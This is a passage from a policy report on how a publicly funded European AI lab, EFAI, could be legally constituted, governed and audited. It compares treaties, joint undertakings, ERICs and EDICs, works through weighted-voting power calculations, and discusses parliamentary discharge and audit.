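A European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) is a body that states set up under a 2009 EU regulation to run a shared research facility. The founders agree on statutes and apply to the European Commission, which consults a committee of national officials and then adopts a decision. For CLARIN, a network of language archives, the Commission's *Commission Decision of 29 February 2012* (2012) established the consortium and annexed the statutes its members had agreed. EU law does not require any parliament to vote on an ERIC, although a country's own rules may.

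The Commission's decision to establish a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) is the last step in a process that can take years. CLARIN's preparatory project began in 2008, four years before the decision, and much of that time was spent settling who would join and pay. An ERIC's statutes set the terms for leaving and often prevent members from withdrawing in the first few years. The Commission must approve changes to the most important provisions, and if an ERIC seriously breaks the rules, the Commission can shut it down by repealing the founding decision. An ERIC may do only limited commercial work, so the form would suit a research lab better than one that planned to fund itself through sales.

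The Élysée announced that EFAI would be an EDIC, a newer legal form similar to the ERIC. An EDIC needs at least three member states, and they too apply to the Commission.

### A non-profit under one country's law

An association or foundation is, in principle, the fastest option. Once the founders agree, a notary or registrar can create one in weeks, and no other state has to approve it. The Flemish government founded Imec, a chip research centre in Leuven, as a non-profit in 1984. In 1993, European radio astronomers set up their joint institute in Dwingeloo as a Dutch foundation.

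Dutch foundations have a board but no members. A government can leave by giving up its seat and ending its payments, but while it stays it has no members' assembly in which to question the board, unless the statutes create an equivalent. Founders from other countries also depend on the Netherlands, whose parliament can change the law on foundations and whose courts can dissolve a foundation. Governments can tolerate this dependence in radio astronomy, but they may be less willing to accept it for an AI model that their hospitals use.

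### A company owned by states

A company can begin informally, as Airbus did. France, West Germany and the United Kingdom agreed to develop an airliner in 1967. The British government pulled out in April 1969, and the other two signed a new agreement that May. Engineers worked on the aircraft throughout, but French and German manufacturers did not set up Airbus Industrie until December 1970, about 19 months after the new agreement. The company belonged to the manufacturers rather than the governments.

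Until 2001, Airbus was a French partnership called a *groupement d'intérêt économique*. It did not have to publish full accounts, so taxpayers who had lent money to develop the aircraft could see little of how that money was used. It then became an ordinary company. Shareholders can vote to change or wind up such a company, and they can leave by selling their shares if they can agree on a price. BAE Systems sold its 20 per cent of Airbus in 2006 for €2.75 billion, much less than it had hoped.

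Governments can combine a company with a treaty. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany did so in 1970 for the uranium enrichment business that became Urenco. The company runs the business, while a committee of the three governments oversees security and the spread of the technology. An AI lab could use a similar division, with managers running the business and governments controlling the model weights.

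Parliamentary approval and speed vary most across the forms:

| Form | Parliamentary approval | Audit | Transparency law | Courts | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | Usually a vote in each member state | Auditors chosen by members | Its own rules | Largely immune from national courts | 33 months for CERN |
| Joint undertaking | European Parliament consulted | European Court of Auditors | EU access law | Mainly EU courts | 10 months for EuroHPC, 32 to autonomy |
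| ERIC | None under EU law | Host country's rules | Statutes and host country's law | National courts for most outsiders | About 4 years for CLARIN |
| EDIC | None for the individual consortium | Statutes and host country's rules | Statutes and host country's law | Mainly host country's courts | 4 to 12 months for approval alone |
| National non-profit | Only if national law requires it | Host country's rules | Host country's law | Host country's courts | Weeks once founders agree |
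| State-owned company | Sometimes, for shares or loans | Company auditors | Company reporting rules | National courts | 19 months for Airbus |

### Treaty or joint undertaking

Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI research laboratories, want a treaty organisation. Writing in Science|Business, they accuse the Commission of "playing with words" when it likens its gigafactories to CERN, and they attribute CERN's success to six features:

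- An international treaty gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
- It is free from direct control by industry, any one country or any one organisation, including the Commission, and takes only public money.
- Each member sends a scientific delegate and a political one to the governing body.
- Its funding is substantial and lasts for decades, because the treaty binds members.
- It brings talent, money and machines together in one place.
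- Scientists from all the member states work there and take what they learn home.

Only some of this needs a treaty. Any lab's statutes could give each country two delegates or put everyone on one site, and secondments would spread knowledge under any legal form.

The claim about money is partly right. A treaty obliges members to pay for as long as they belong, but they can leave. In May 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave CERN to save money. Physicists protested, and the chancellor overruled him within two weeks. The convention allowed Austria to leave, so CERN's standing probably kept it in, and a new lab will not have that standing for years. CERN's funding is also no longer entirely public. In December 2025 private donors pledged about €860 million towards its next collider, slightly more than companies have promised EFAI.

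Their best argument is that a joint undertaking can hardly be independent of the Commission, which proposes its founding law, sits on its board and manages much of the EU money it receives. An essay from Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, similarly argues that legal immunities and direct contributions from governments give CERN more protection from political pressure than even national laboratories have. That protection is good for physics, but when ministers can't easily influence a lab's director, voters can't either, and this could be a serious fault in a lab that trains powerful models.

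CFG started with seven legal requirements for the lab, which Petropoulos and colleagues list. The lab must be able to pay competitive salaries, take money from the EU, governments and companies, develop commercial products, and share the benefits among contributors. It must also stay under public control, admit like-minded countries outside the EU as full members, and start soon after the formal proposal. CFG asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to compare the legal models of CERN, Euratom, the European Research Council, EuroHPC, ERICs and Imec. The Good Lobby concluded that a joint undertaking would fit best if the founders adapted it.

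Joint undertakings have practical advantages. They exist to combine public and private money for research, they can support commercial applications, and their boards can include companies and countries outside the EU. The European Research Council is unsuitable because it cannot act as its own legal entity or carry out joint research with private partners. Petropoulos and colleagues' only objection to a treaty is that it would take too long, but negotiators could write the other six requirements into one.

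Two of the advantages that Petropoulos and colleagues see in a joint undertaking are less certain than they seem. The first is the freedom to set pay. EuroHPC adopted the EU's staff rules, and they quote the European Court of Auditors' finding that it recruited only 21 additional people in 2023, for a total of 36. They consider those rules a voluntary restriction that a new lab should refuse. But the EU's other current joint undertakings follow the same rules, so the lab's founders would have to persuade the Council to make an exception.

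Full membership for countries outside the EU is the other doubtful advantage. The United Kingdom takes part in EuroHPC, which has 38 participating states according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *AI Factories*, but it has no minister in the Council of the EU, which can rewrite or repeal EuroHPC's founding regulation. Of the two forms, only a treaty would give the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Canada an equal say over the lab's basic rules.

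### Is a treaty worth the wait?

CFG is probably right that a treaty would take years. CERN's example may even understate the time needed, because, as Chatham House notes, it is arguably harder to start an international body now than it was just after the Second World War. The treaty for the more recent SKA Observatory, which is building giant radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa, took more than five years. Negotiations opened in October 2015, governments signed the treaty in March 2019, and it took effect in January 2021.

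If the cost of the largest training runs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found, it would rise about elevenfold in the time CERN took and about a hundredfold in the time SKA took. A budget fixed at the start of talks would be far too small by the end. Any treaty for an AI lab should therefore settle the rules and leave the budget amounts to later votes.

Ratification is slow, but it gives each parliament a public vote. Before the Sejm decided whether to approve the treaty, for example, a Polish minister would have to explain what the lab may build and who can stop it. A treaty supported by both government and opposition would also be more likely to survive an election. However, parliaments generally cannot amend a treaty, and governments with secure majorities seldom lose these votes.

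A treaty's democratic authority comes from the parliamentary vote and the debate before it. The months officials spend checking translations and waiting for a slot in the timetable do not add to it. EU law does not prevent a government from asking its parliament to approve the statutes before it joins a joint undertaking or an EDIC. Seven such votes, perhaps within three or four months, would give these quicker forms much of a treaty's authority. But they would not protect the agreement afterwards, because the Council could still change a joint undertaking's mission by majority.

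Founders can also start with a legal form that is quick to set up and convert it later. A British non-profit company did much of SKA's design work while diplomats negotiated. The radio astronomy institute in Dwingeloo was a Dutch foundation for 21 years before it became an ERIC, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 12 December 2014* (2014) required it to keep its statutes up to date and public. The European Spallation Source, a neutron research facility in Lund, began as a company jointly owned by Sweden and Denmark and became an ERIC in 2015.

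If a lab starts work under a temporary legal form, parliaments may end up voting on something that already exists. If a parliament had refused to ratify CERN's convention in the summer of 1954, only a building site would have been lost. But if a temporary AI lab trains a powerful model and publishes the weights, a later refusal to ratify cannot undo the release. Until the permanent form takes effect, a temporary lab should therefore have a cap on its computing power and no authority to release powerful models.

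With those limits, a joint undertaking or an EDIC seems good enough for research on EFAI's scale. A treaty is worth waiting for if the lab would spend €30 billion and aim for the frontier, as CFG proposes.

### What EFAI's form implies

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union created the EDIC through *Decision (EU) 2022/2481* (2022), which they adopted under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure after the draft had gone to national parliaments. Elected representatives have therefore approved the legal form, but they did so four years before this lab's launch, and EU law does not require another parliamentary vote. The decision's annex lists project areas such as supercomputers and shared data but no AI research lab, so EFAI may have to rely on a general clause that admits other projects needed for the EU's digital objectives.

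National budget rules may not require a parliamentary vote either. Parliaments normally have to approve new spending, but EFAI's members are mostly lending computers, and much of that hardware may already be funded. A government might therefore be able to lend millions of GPU hours by administrative decision. Parliaments that want a say should probably ask for one before the application is submitted.

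Approval of an EDIC can be quick. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025) set up the Digital Commons EDIC, which supports open-source software, less than four months after four founders of EFAI (France, Italy, Germany and the Netherlands) applied. Approval of an EDIC for public administration took almost exactly a year, according to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2414* (2025).

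Once established, a consortium needs more time to start work. The European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026) gives dates for three consortia that the Commission established in 2024. The language technology consortium, which takes part in OpenEuroLLM, became fully operational after 11 months. The blockchain consortium's director started 17 months after the founding decision, and the consortium that builds digital models of cities appointed its director after 21 months.

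To open between April and June 2027, as Telecompaper reports it will, EFAI would have to move much faster than any of these, even with the Commission's promised fast track. Otherwise it will start work inside an existing institute or company, before its assembly has met or appointed a director. The founders should say now who would be in charge during that period, and could cap EFAI's computing at, say, 10 million GPU hours.

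An EDIC can also admit members after it is founded. The consortium for city models has grown from 11 founding members to 15, and Ukraine belongs to the one for public administration, so Britain or Switzerland could perhaps join EFAI without a new treaty. Private organisations can take part if the statutes allow it, so the drafters would decide what role Schwarz Digits and AMD could have.

The lab's statutes will not automatically bind companies that grow out of it. The Centre for Future Generations says EFAI's predecessor, the European Frontier AI Initiative, planned to hand over "incubated champions" once private capital could take over. If EFAI does the same, a start-up could leave with a model trained on public computers, and the consortium's assembly would have no authority over what the start-up did with it. The lab's founders would need to attach conditions to the licence or sale, such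 as a ban on releasing the weights without an outside safety review.

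## Deciding who votes and who may join

A lab's legal form usually gives its members an assembly or council, but the founders still have to decide how many votes each member gets, how many votes a decision needs, and who may become a member. These choices determine which governments can stop a project.

### Voting rules in existing organisations

CERN has the simplest system. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote in the Council. Members pay according to national income, so Germany provides about a fifth of the budget but has the same vote as Estonia. Most decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting. Approving a new programme or appointing or dismissing the Director-General requires two-thirds of all members, so being absent has the same effect as voting "no". Admitting a new state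 requires unanimity.

Giving each country one vote protects small states, but it can let countries with a minority of the population outvote the rest. Luxembourg, Finland, the Netherlands and Poland have about 22 per cent of the population of EFAI's seven founding countries. If EFAI adopted this rule, which is CERN's default, those four governments could outvote Germany, France and Italy.

Governments created Intelsat to run a shared satellite network and privatised it in 2001. Before then, its members had votes in proportion to their investment, which largely followed their use of the satellites. Under the agreement, published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all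 but three governors, however few votes they held.

The cap mattered because Comsat, the American member, had held a majority of the votes under an earlier interim agreement. With 40 per cent, Comsat could still prevent a two-thirds majority, but it could not block a proposal unless three other governors also opposed it.

A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts, often one of states and one of population. EuroHPC uses this rule for some decisions and other rules for the rest. Under the statutes that the European Union gave it in 2021, the EU holds half of all the votes and the Commission casts them as a block, so nothing can pass without the Commission. The participating states share the other half in ways that depend on the subject:

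- **Administration**, including new members, the administrative budget and the choice of director: each state has an equal share, and at least half of the states' votes must be in favour.
- **Planning and siting supercomputers:** only EU member states vote. At least 55 per cent of them must agree, and they must have at least 65 per cent of the population.
- **Tenders for a particular machine, or its sale:** states vote in proportion to what they contributed to it, and a decision needs 75 per cent of all votes.
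- **Research, skills and networks:** a proposal needs 55 per cent of all the participating states' votes in one round and then the double majority of EU member states in another.

The 75 per cent threshold is easier to meet than it looks, because the EU provides 50 of the 75 points and the other 25 can come from states that made half of the national contributions. A country outside the EU, such as Norway, can vote on the director but not on where to put a supercomputer.

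In January 2026 the European Union applied the same double majority to the selection of AI gigafactories. It will pay at most 17 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, but it keeps half the votes on EuroHPC's board. The EU's power on the board comes much more from its position as the common institution than from how much it pays.

### A worked example

A member's share of the votes can be very different from its power. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes (6 per cent) in the Council of the European Economic Community, where a qualified majority was 12. The other five members each had either four votes or two, so any combination of them had an even total. Luxembourg's vote could raise a total from 10 to 11 or from 12 to 13, but never from 11 to 12, so it had no power under that rule.

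The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, measures this. The calculation starts with every combination of members that can pass a decision. A member is decisive in a combination if the others in it could not pass the decision without that member. A member's index is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

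Suppose states A, B, C and D contribute 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a lab's budget and have votes in the same proportions. A decision needs 67 per cent. Five combinations can win:

- A and B have 70 per cent, and both are decisive.
- A, B and C have 90 per cent. A and B are decisive, but C could leave without changing the result.
- A, B and D have 80 per cent, and again only A and B are decisive.
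- A, C and D have 70 per cent, and all three are decisive.
- All four have 100 per cent. Only A is decisive, because B, C and D have just 60 per cent without it.

That makes ten decisive cases, of which A has five, B has three, and C and D have one each. C pays twice as much as D but has the same power. A also has a veto, since no combination can win without it.

Now suppose that at least three of the four states must agree as well. A and B can no longer decide alone. The four remaining combinations produce ten decisive cases again, with four for A and two for each of the others. The smaller states gain, but A keeps its veto. Small changes in the wording produce other results:

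| What a decision needs | A | B | C | D | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of four states, one vote each | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | Nobody |
| 67% of contributions | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | A |
| 67% of contributions and three states | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | A |
| 67% of contributions or three states | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% | Nobody |
| 60% of contributions | 42% | 25% | 25% | 8% | Nobody |

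Changing "and" to "or", as Intelsat did with its alternative majority, removes A's veto and makes B as powerful as A. Lowering the threshold from 67 to 60 per cent also removes the veto, because B, C and D can then pass a decision without A. The threshold may therefore matter more than the weights, even if founders negotiate the weights for months and accept a customary two-thirds threshold without discussion.

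The index treats every combination as equally likely, although France and Germany, for example, agree with each other more often than they would by chance. It also does not measure the power to decide what comes to a vote. In EuroHPC, the Commission draws up the list of candidates for director, and the board can dismiss a director only if the Commission proposes it.

The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when members reach no decision. If a large training run needs the approval of 67 per cent, A can block it alone. If the director may go ahead unless 67 per cent vote to stop, B, C and D together cannot stop the run without A. For risky projects, the statutes should therefore require a vote to start and make them easy to stop.

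### What the weights mean for citizens

Suppose A is rich and has 10 million people, while B has 60 million, C has 20 million and D has 10 million. If votes are allocated by contribution and a decision needs 67 per cent of them, A, C and D can overrule B even though they have only 40 per cent of the people. B, C and D cannot pass a decision without A, despite having 90 per cent of the people.

Dividing each state's power by its population gives a resident of A ten times the influence of a resident of B. This exaggerates the gap, because one voter's chance of swaying a national election falls more slowly than the population grows. In 1946, the British scientist Lionel Penrose reasoned that, under simple assumptions, this chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the population. By his method, the gap is about fourfold.

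Taxpayers in A can reply that they each pay eight times as much as people in B (€40 compared with €5 if the budget is €1 billion). That is a good argument for giving A more say over the budget, but a weak one for giving it more say over a dangerous model, because a resident of B has as much to lose from an attack on a hospital as a resident of A does.

Weighting votes by population can also give one member a veto. If a decision needs the support of 55 per cent of the states and 65 per cent of the people, B can block it alone and has 40 per cent of the power, as A did under the combined rule in the table. The Council of the EU prevents this by requiring at least four members to block a decision. A lab with seven members could require two or three.

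If decisions required both 67 per cent of contributions and 65 per cent of the population, A and B could pass anything together, and nothing could pass without both of them. C and D would pay 30 per cent of the budget and have no power. It is better to use different rules for different subjects, as EuroHPC does, with contributions counting for spending, and states and population counting for decisions that create risks. Founders should calculate each member's power under every proposed rule and publish the results before parliaments debate the statutes. With seven members there are only 128 combinations, so the calculation takes a few minutes on a computer.

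### The boards in CFG's plan

CFG's *Building CERN for AI* would put a Member Representative Board at the top of the lab, with one political representative from each member state. Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians over scientists or industry leaders because AI is already political, and they would rather have governments exercise influence openly than behind a board that looks neutral. Each state's voting weight could depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The paper leaves the exact threshold to the founders, although the example of the four states shows how much depends on it.

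The Commission might have a seat as a tie-breaker, a much smaller role than it has in EuroHPC. This would seldom matter, since a proposal that needs a supermajority fails if the votes split evenly, and exact ties are unlikely when votes are weighted by investment. The rule for appointing representatives matters more. Each state would nominate its own representative, but the other members would have to approve the choice by supermajority. Poland's partners could therefore reject the person Poland's elected government chose to represent it. This approval requirement weakens the chain of delegation, and the founders should drop it.

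The board would appoint the executive director, set the terms of membership and receive quarterly reports. Two expert boards would advise it, one on scaling and deployment and the other on whether the lab was keeping to its purpose. The second, the Mission Alignment Board, would audit strategic matters and publish some of its findings, without interference from managers. It would also draft a plan, with triggers agreed in advance, for changing the lab's governance as AI becomes more capable.

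Members of the Mission Alignment Board would propose their own successors, and the governments could approve or reject them but not suggest others. This would prevent a new government from filling the board with its friends, and staggered terms would preserve experience. But people tend to choose successors who think as they do, so the first members could shape the board's outlook for decades. If they all came from AI research, for instance, they might never propose a hospital manager or a trade unionist who would ask different questions.

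The board would also advise on which research programmes to start and then audit the lab's strategy, so it would be judging its own advice. Someone else should do one of these jobs. A separate nominating committee would solve the succession problem. An independent committee already identifies candidates for the Scientific Council of the European Research Council, which funds basic research. A lab could add nominations from national audit offices and patients' groups, and limit everyone to a single term.

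The Member Representative Board would work "without formal external oversight". It would have an obligation to serve the citizens of all the member countries, but nobody could enforce it. Although each representative would answer to their own government, no one would judge what the board did as a whole.

CFG's preferred legal form, a joint undertaking, would supply some of the missing oversight through the EU's auditors, anti-fraud investigators and law on access to documents. These safeguards mostly concern money, legality and records, and would not show whether the board was wise to approve a training run. It would help to publish how each member voted and why, with a delay if security requires it. Poland's parliament could then check a minister's claim to have opposed a decision. A review every three years by people the board did not choose would also help.

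### Where political control should stop

Governments that pay for a lab will want to influence its work, and some influence is harmful. A minister might press the director to hire a political ally, drop an embarrassing study or buy from a company in a marginal constituency. Petropoulos and colleagues, who cite political interference at the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council, want governments to control strategy and leave daily decisions to the director. They recommend the European Space Agency (ESA) as a model.

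The European Space Agency's convention divides the work between a Council of member states and a Director General. Council members must agree unanimously on the level of resources for the agency's basic activities and science programme over five years. They approve those activities by a majority of all members and the annual general budget by a two-thirds majority. The Director General runs the agency and appoints most of its staff. Neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them.

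In practice the line is less clear than CFG's description suggests. ESA's Council also adopts annual work plans and appoints senior managers on the Director General's recommendation, and the Director General must follow its directives. Delegates would have many chances to interfere in details if they wanted to. CFG's plan has a similar problem. It keeps governments out of daily operations, but the lab's directors would need the governments' permission to add a layer of management.

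Member states are most strongly tempted to favour their own industries. Under ESA's policy of "geographical return", companies in each member state receive contracts roughly in proportion to what that state pays. The policy helps ministers defend the cost at home, and ESA would probably have less money without it. But the best supplier can lose a contract because its country has already received its share. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi recommended phasing out the policy.

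An AI lab would face the same pressure over data centres, cloud contracts and start-ups. CFG's plan for research programmes and computing hubs in several countries would give more members a visible return on their money, but it could make it harder to bring staff together. Giving members their return in computing time is safer. The EU does this in its gigafactories, where it and each participating state get access in proportion to what they paid. A government that receives 20 per cent of the public computing time can offer it to its own researchers without influencing which company builds the machine.

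The gigafactory rules also offer a good model for dividing decisions between governments and managers. Each gigafactory will have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that paid for the facility. Managers need the body's advance approval for sensitive deals with foreign users, major changes of ownership or finance, and a significant change of purpose. Otherwise the consortium runs the facility. EFAI could adopt a similar list and add any project that would use more than, say, 10 million GPU hours, a tenth of its annual allowance. Its assembly should be able to refuse such a project or ask for changes, but not replace it with one a minister prefers.

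Directors also need some protection from the governments that appoint them. CERN and ESA both require the votes of two-thirds of all members to dismiss a director. In a lab with seven members, that means five votes, so three governments could keep a director in whom the other four had lost confidence. Requiring four votes and published reasons would still protect the director from any single government, and would make the threat of dismissal more credible.

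### Who may become a member

CFG proposes two tiers of membership. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would join less sensitive research and use models that the lab runs on its own computers. Both would pay, but full members would pay much more. CFG wants the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, partly to show that the admission rules work for countries outside the EU.

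Founders would keep a special status under this plan. Strategic decisions could need separate supermajorities of the full members and the founding members. If seven founders later admitted 13 more countries and both thresholds were two-thirds, three founders could block a proposal that the other 17 members supported. Founders have some reason to protect the lab's original purpose, but after ten years or so, a country that has paid its share should have the same rights as the founders.

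The rules for admission can also be too strict. CERN and ESA require unanimity, so one government can keep a country out because of an unrelated dispute. EuroHPC requires only the EU's vote and half of the states' votes. Both CERN and ESA charge late entrants for what earlier members have built, but CERN bases the charge on past capital spending and ESA bases it on the current value of its assets. ESA's method suits an AI lab better because CFG expects AI chips to last about four years on average. Under CERN's method, a country that joined after five years would help pay for machines the lab had already replaced.

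Proposals for larger labs differ on who belongs at the centre. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts middle-sized economies there. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. If votes depend on contributions, such a partnership should count researchers as well as computing capacity, since some members will have far more of one than the other.

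By contrast, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a public-private lab led by the United States with its allies, who would join partly to get access to advanced chips. If votes were proportional to contributions and the United States supplied 75 per cent of the computing, it could pass any decision requiring a two-thirds majority without its allies' support. Capping its share of the vote at 40 per cent, as Intelsat did, would let it block such decisions but not pass them alone. The allies would also need guaranteed access to the chips even if they voted against the United States, or their votes would mean little.

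#### Governments that are not democratic

CFG suggests that the membership criteria could cover democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members. There is also a reasonable case for working with authoritarian governments, because accidents and misuse cross borders and excluded governments may build their own systems with less care. But giving such a government a seat gives its rulers a say but not its citizens, and access to model weights could help it monitor them. A lab would do better to share safety research with these governments and invite their scientists to discuss it, without offering votes or weights.

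Observer status allows this kind of contact, and members can end it more easily than they can end a membership. Under CERN's *Council rules of procedure*, granting observer status requires the votes of two-thirds of all member states. The Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

A member that stops being democratic after it joins is a harder case. Since 1999, the EU has been able to suspend a member's votes for serious breaches of EU values, but by 2025 it had never done so. The other governments must first agree unanimously that a breach exists, so two offenders can protect each other. A lab could let two-thirds of the other members suspend a member's vote after an outside body, such as a human rights court, has found a serious breach.

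CFG's list of penalties ranges from suspending votes to expulsion, and the grounds include "deliberate obstruction" of the lab's mission. The statutes would have to define this term very narrowly. A government that repeatedly votes against large training runs because it thinks they are dangerous could look obstructive to members who want to move quickly, even though it may be the one exercising proper oversight.

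#### Countries that cannot pay

Many countries will use the lab's models without being able to fund it. Abecassis and colleagues warn that states without their own frontier models must either depend on American and Chinese systems or do without them and fall behind. A lab formed by middle-sized economies would leave a country such as Bangladesh with much the same choice. It would have one more supplier, which is an improvement, but no influence over the lab.

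CFG would require even partial members to pay. CERN can reduce the contributions of countries with low incomes. Intelsat went further, with some members holding an investment share of only 0.05 per cent. At EFAI, that share would be 50,000 GPU hours a year, worth €100,000 at €2 an hour. Groups of at least five small Intelsat members from one region could also choose a governor together, however little they had invested. There could be at most two such governors per region and five in all.

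These governors had few votes under weighted voting, but they received the papers, spoke in meetings and had an equal vote when a decision needed the support of all but three governors. A lab could reserve two or three seats for groups of countries that use its models, with no vote on the budget but a full vote on rules for foreign users. This would not give the nurse in Dhaka much control, but her government would hear about a release in advance and could object at the meeting.

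### What private funders should get

A company that gives a lab hundreds of millions of euros will expect something in return, perhaps a seat on the board, early access to research, a licence for the models or the chance to sell equipment to the lab. CFG's 2024 proposal accepted private co-funding after rigorous screening, and *Building CERN for AI* limits companies to an advisory role in governance. Companies could still fund particular programmes and receive part of the intellectual property.

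Advisers can have considerable influence even without a vote. EuroHPC's private members are industry associations, whose chairs attend board meetings and can speak but not vote. The associations also appoint up to half of the 12 people in the group that proposes research priorities, so industry may have written much of the plan before governments vote on it. That can improve the plan, since companies know what they need, but researchers without a commercial interest should have at least as many seats as industry in any such group.

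Giving a company a vote has a precedent in Intelsat, where Comsat, a private company with shareholders, represented the United States. The US government could instruct Comsat, however, whereas companies in an AI lab would normally vote in their own interest.

EFAI's statutes, which are still unpublished, will have to specify what Schwarz Digits and AMD receive. EU law gives member states a majority of the votes in an EDIC's assembly, however much others contribute. The Commission attends without a vote, but it can veto decisions about activities funded by centrally managed EU programmes.

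A majority for the states would not be enough to keep companies from blocking decisions. If EFAI's public computing time is worth €1 billion over five years, the private partners' €800 million is about 44 per cent of the total. If votes were proportional to contributions and a decision needed two-thirds, the seven governments would have only 56 per cent and could not act without some of the companies' votes. If each GPU hour were valued at half as much, the companies' share would rise to 62 per cent, and only the legal majority for states would keep them from controlling the assembly. EuroHPC leaves less room for disputes over valuation when it allocates votes on a particular supercomputer, because it counts contributions in kind only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them beforehand.

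AMD's position needs particular care because the company makes chips that EFAI may buy. If part of AMD's contribution is hardware, the lab's engineers will write software for it, and changing supplier later will be expensive. The EU requires stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest when suppliers belong to a gigafactory consortium. EFAI's statutes could apply the same principle by excluding AMD from discussions of chip purchases and Schwarz Digits, which sells cloud services, from discussions of cloud contracts.

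Even without a seat, companies can exert pressure by threatening to stop paying. Spread evenly, €800 million over five years is €160 million a year, and a director who depends on next year's instalment will think carefully before publishing research that embarrasses a funder. The founders should make the payments binding for all five years and publish the contracts, including any rights to models or early results. In return, the companies could have observer seats and a fixed amount of computing time, on the same safety terms as other users.

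## Controlling the money through parliaments and auditors

A lab's members vote on how it spends its money, but parliaments decide how much public money it gets, and auditors check where that money went. These checks work fairly well against fraud and bad bookkeeping, but are much weaker against a project that is legal and correctly recorded but a poor use of money.

### One euro on its way to a chip

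Suppose one euro from the EU budget pays for half an hour on one GPU during a training run, at an illustrative price of €2 per GPU hour. If the money goes through a joint undertaking such as EuroHPC, it passes through the stages below. The last two stages follow the procedure described in the *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor.

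| Stage | Who decides | What a parliament or auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year EU budget | Council, with the European Parliament's consent | Parliament can stop it |
| Law creating the spending programme | Parliament and Council | Parliament can stop or amend it |
| Yearly EU budget | Parliament and Council | Parliament can cut the money or hold it in reserve |
| EuroHPC's work programme | Its governing board | Parliament can ask questions |
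| Contract for machines or computing time | Governing board and director | Anyone can read the published notice |
| Choice of the training run | The lab's managers | Usually nothing until afterwards |
| Accounts and audit | EuroHPC, then the Court | The Court can inspect records and publish findings |
| Discharge | Parliament, on the Council's recommendation | Parliament can question the director and refuse approval |

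Parliament can block the money only in the first three stages, when it is part of a large sum for research or digital technology and nobody has yet proposed the training run it would pay for.

Money from a national budget passes through fewer steps. Parliament approves the ministry's budget, the ministry pays the lab or its suppliers, and the national audit office can examine what the ministry did. Parliaments sometimes refuse most of the money requested for a project. In December 2007, the US Congress removed nearly all of the roughly $160 million requested for ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, a year after the United States signed the agreement to build it.

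Some parliaments also approve individual contracts. The budget committee of Germany's Bundestag must approve any defence purchase above €25 million before the ministry signs. A training run of 10 million GPU hours would cost about €20 million at €2 an hour, so a similar threshold for AI would apply only to large projects. Giving seven parliaments a veto over each run would paralyse EFAI, but it could give them a few weeks' notice so that committees could question their ministers before the assembly votes.

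### What discharge and audits can compel

Discharge is the European Parliament's yearly decision on whether to approve how a body carried out its budget. For money spent in 2027, a joint undertaking sends the European Court of Auditors provisional accounts by 1 March 2028 and adopts final ones by 1 July. The Court reports by 15 November. The director then answers questions from Parliament's budgetary control committee, the Council recommends whether to grant discharge by mid-February 2029, and Parliament decides that spring.

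A training run that starts in January 2027 therefore comes up for approval more than two years later. At the growth rate Cottier and colleagues found, the largest runs will cost about seven times as much by then.

Refusing discharge puts political pressure on an institution, but it does not cancel a contract or dismiss anyone. Its effect varies a great deal. Parliament refused discharge to the European Commission in December 1998, and the whole Commission resigned three months later, after independent experts had published a damning report. In October 2022 it refused discharge to Frontex, the EU's border agency, whose director had already left. Parliament has also refused to approve the Council's own accounts year after year, with little effect.

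Parliament has more leverage through the next budget, because it can place part of a body's money in reserve until the body meets a condition. For example, it could require a lab to publish an account of its largest training runs. Parliament would then get the information within months instead of years.

The Court of Auditors can demand documents and inspect the premises of anyone who receives EU money. It cannot stop a payment, fine anyone or order a body to change course. It passes suspected fraud to the EU's anti-fraud office and public prosecutor, though none of its findings on joint undertakings for 2024 required this. Otherwise it relies on publicity and Parliament. The joint undertakings had carried out most of its formal recommendations, but had dealt with fewer than half of its observations from earlier years.

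The Court's checks on any one body are also fairly limited. Private firms audit the accounts, and the Court reviews their work. The Court checked whether grant payments were legal by examining 33 randomly chosen transactions across the research joint undertakings, five of them at EuroHPC. The European Commission's internal auditors also inspect these bodies, but the Commission's yearly report to Parliament on the auditors' work leaves out joint undertakings.

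No parliament holds a discharge vote on CERN's accounts. CERN's Council appoints external auditors, who traditionally come from a member state's national audit office. Poland's audit office did the job for part of the 2010s. The Director-General must give the auditors the information they need, and they report to the Council, which can demand changes or refuse to approve the accounts. A member of the Sejm, Poland's lower house, who objects to the auditors' findings can only question a Polish minister.

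Governments can still act firmly under this system. In 2001, CERN's managers reviewed their costs and disclosed that the Large Hadron Collider, the lab's main accelerator, would cost about 850 million Swiss francs more than planned. The Council appointed an outside review committee, and CERN tightened its cost controls. But the Council had depended on the managers to find the problem and admit it.

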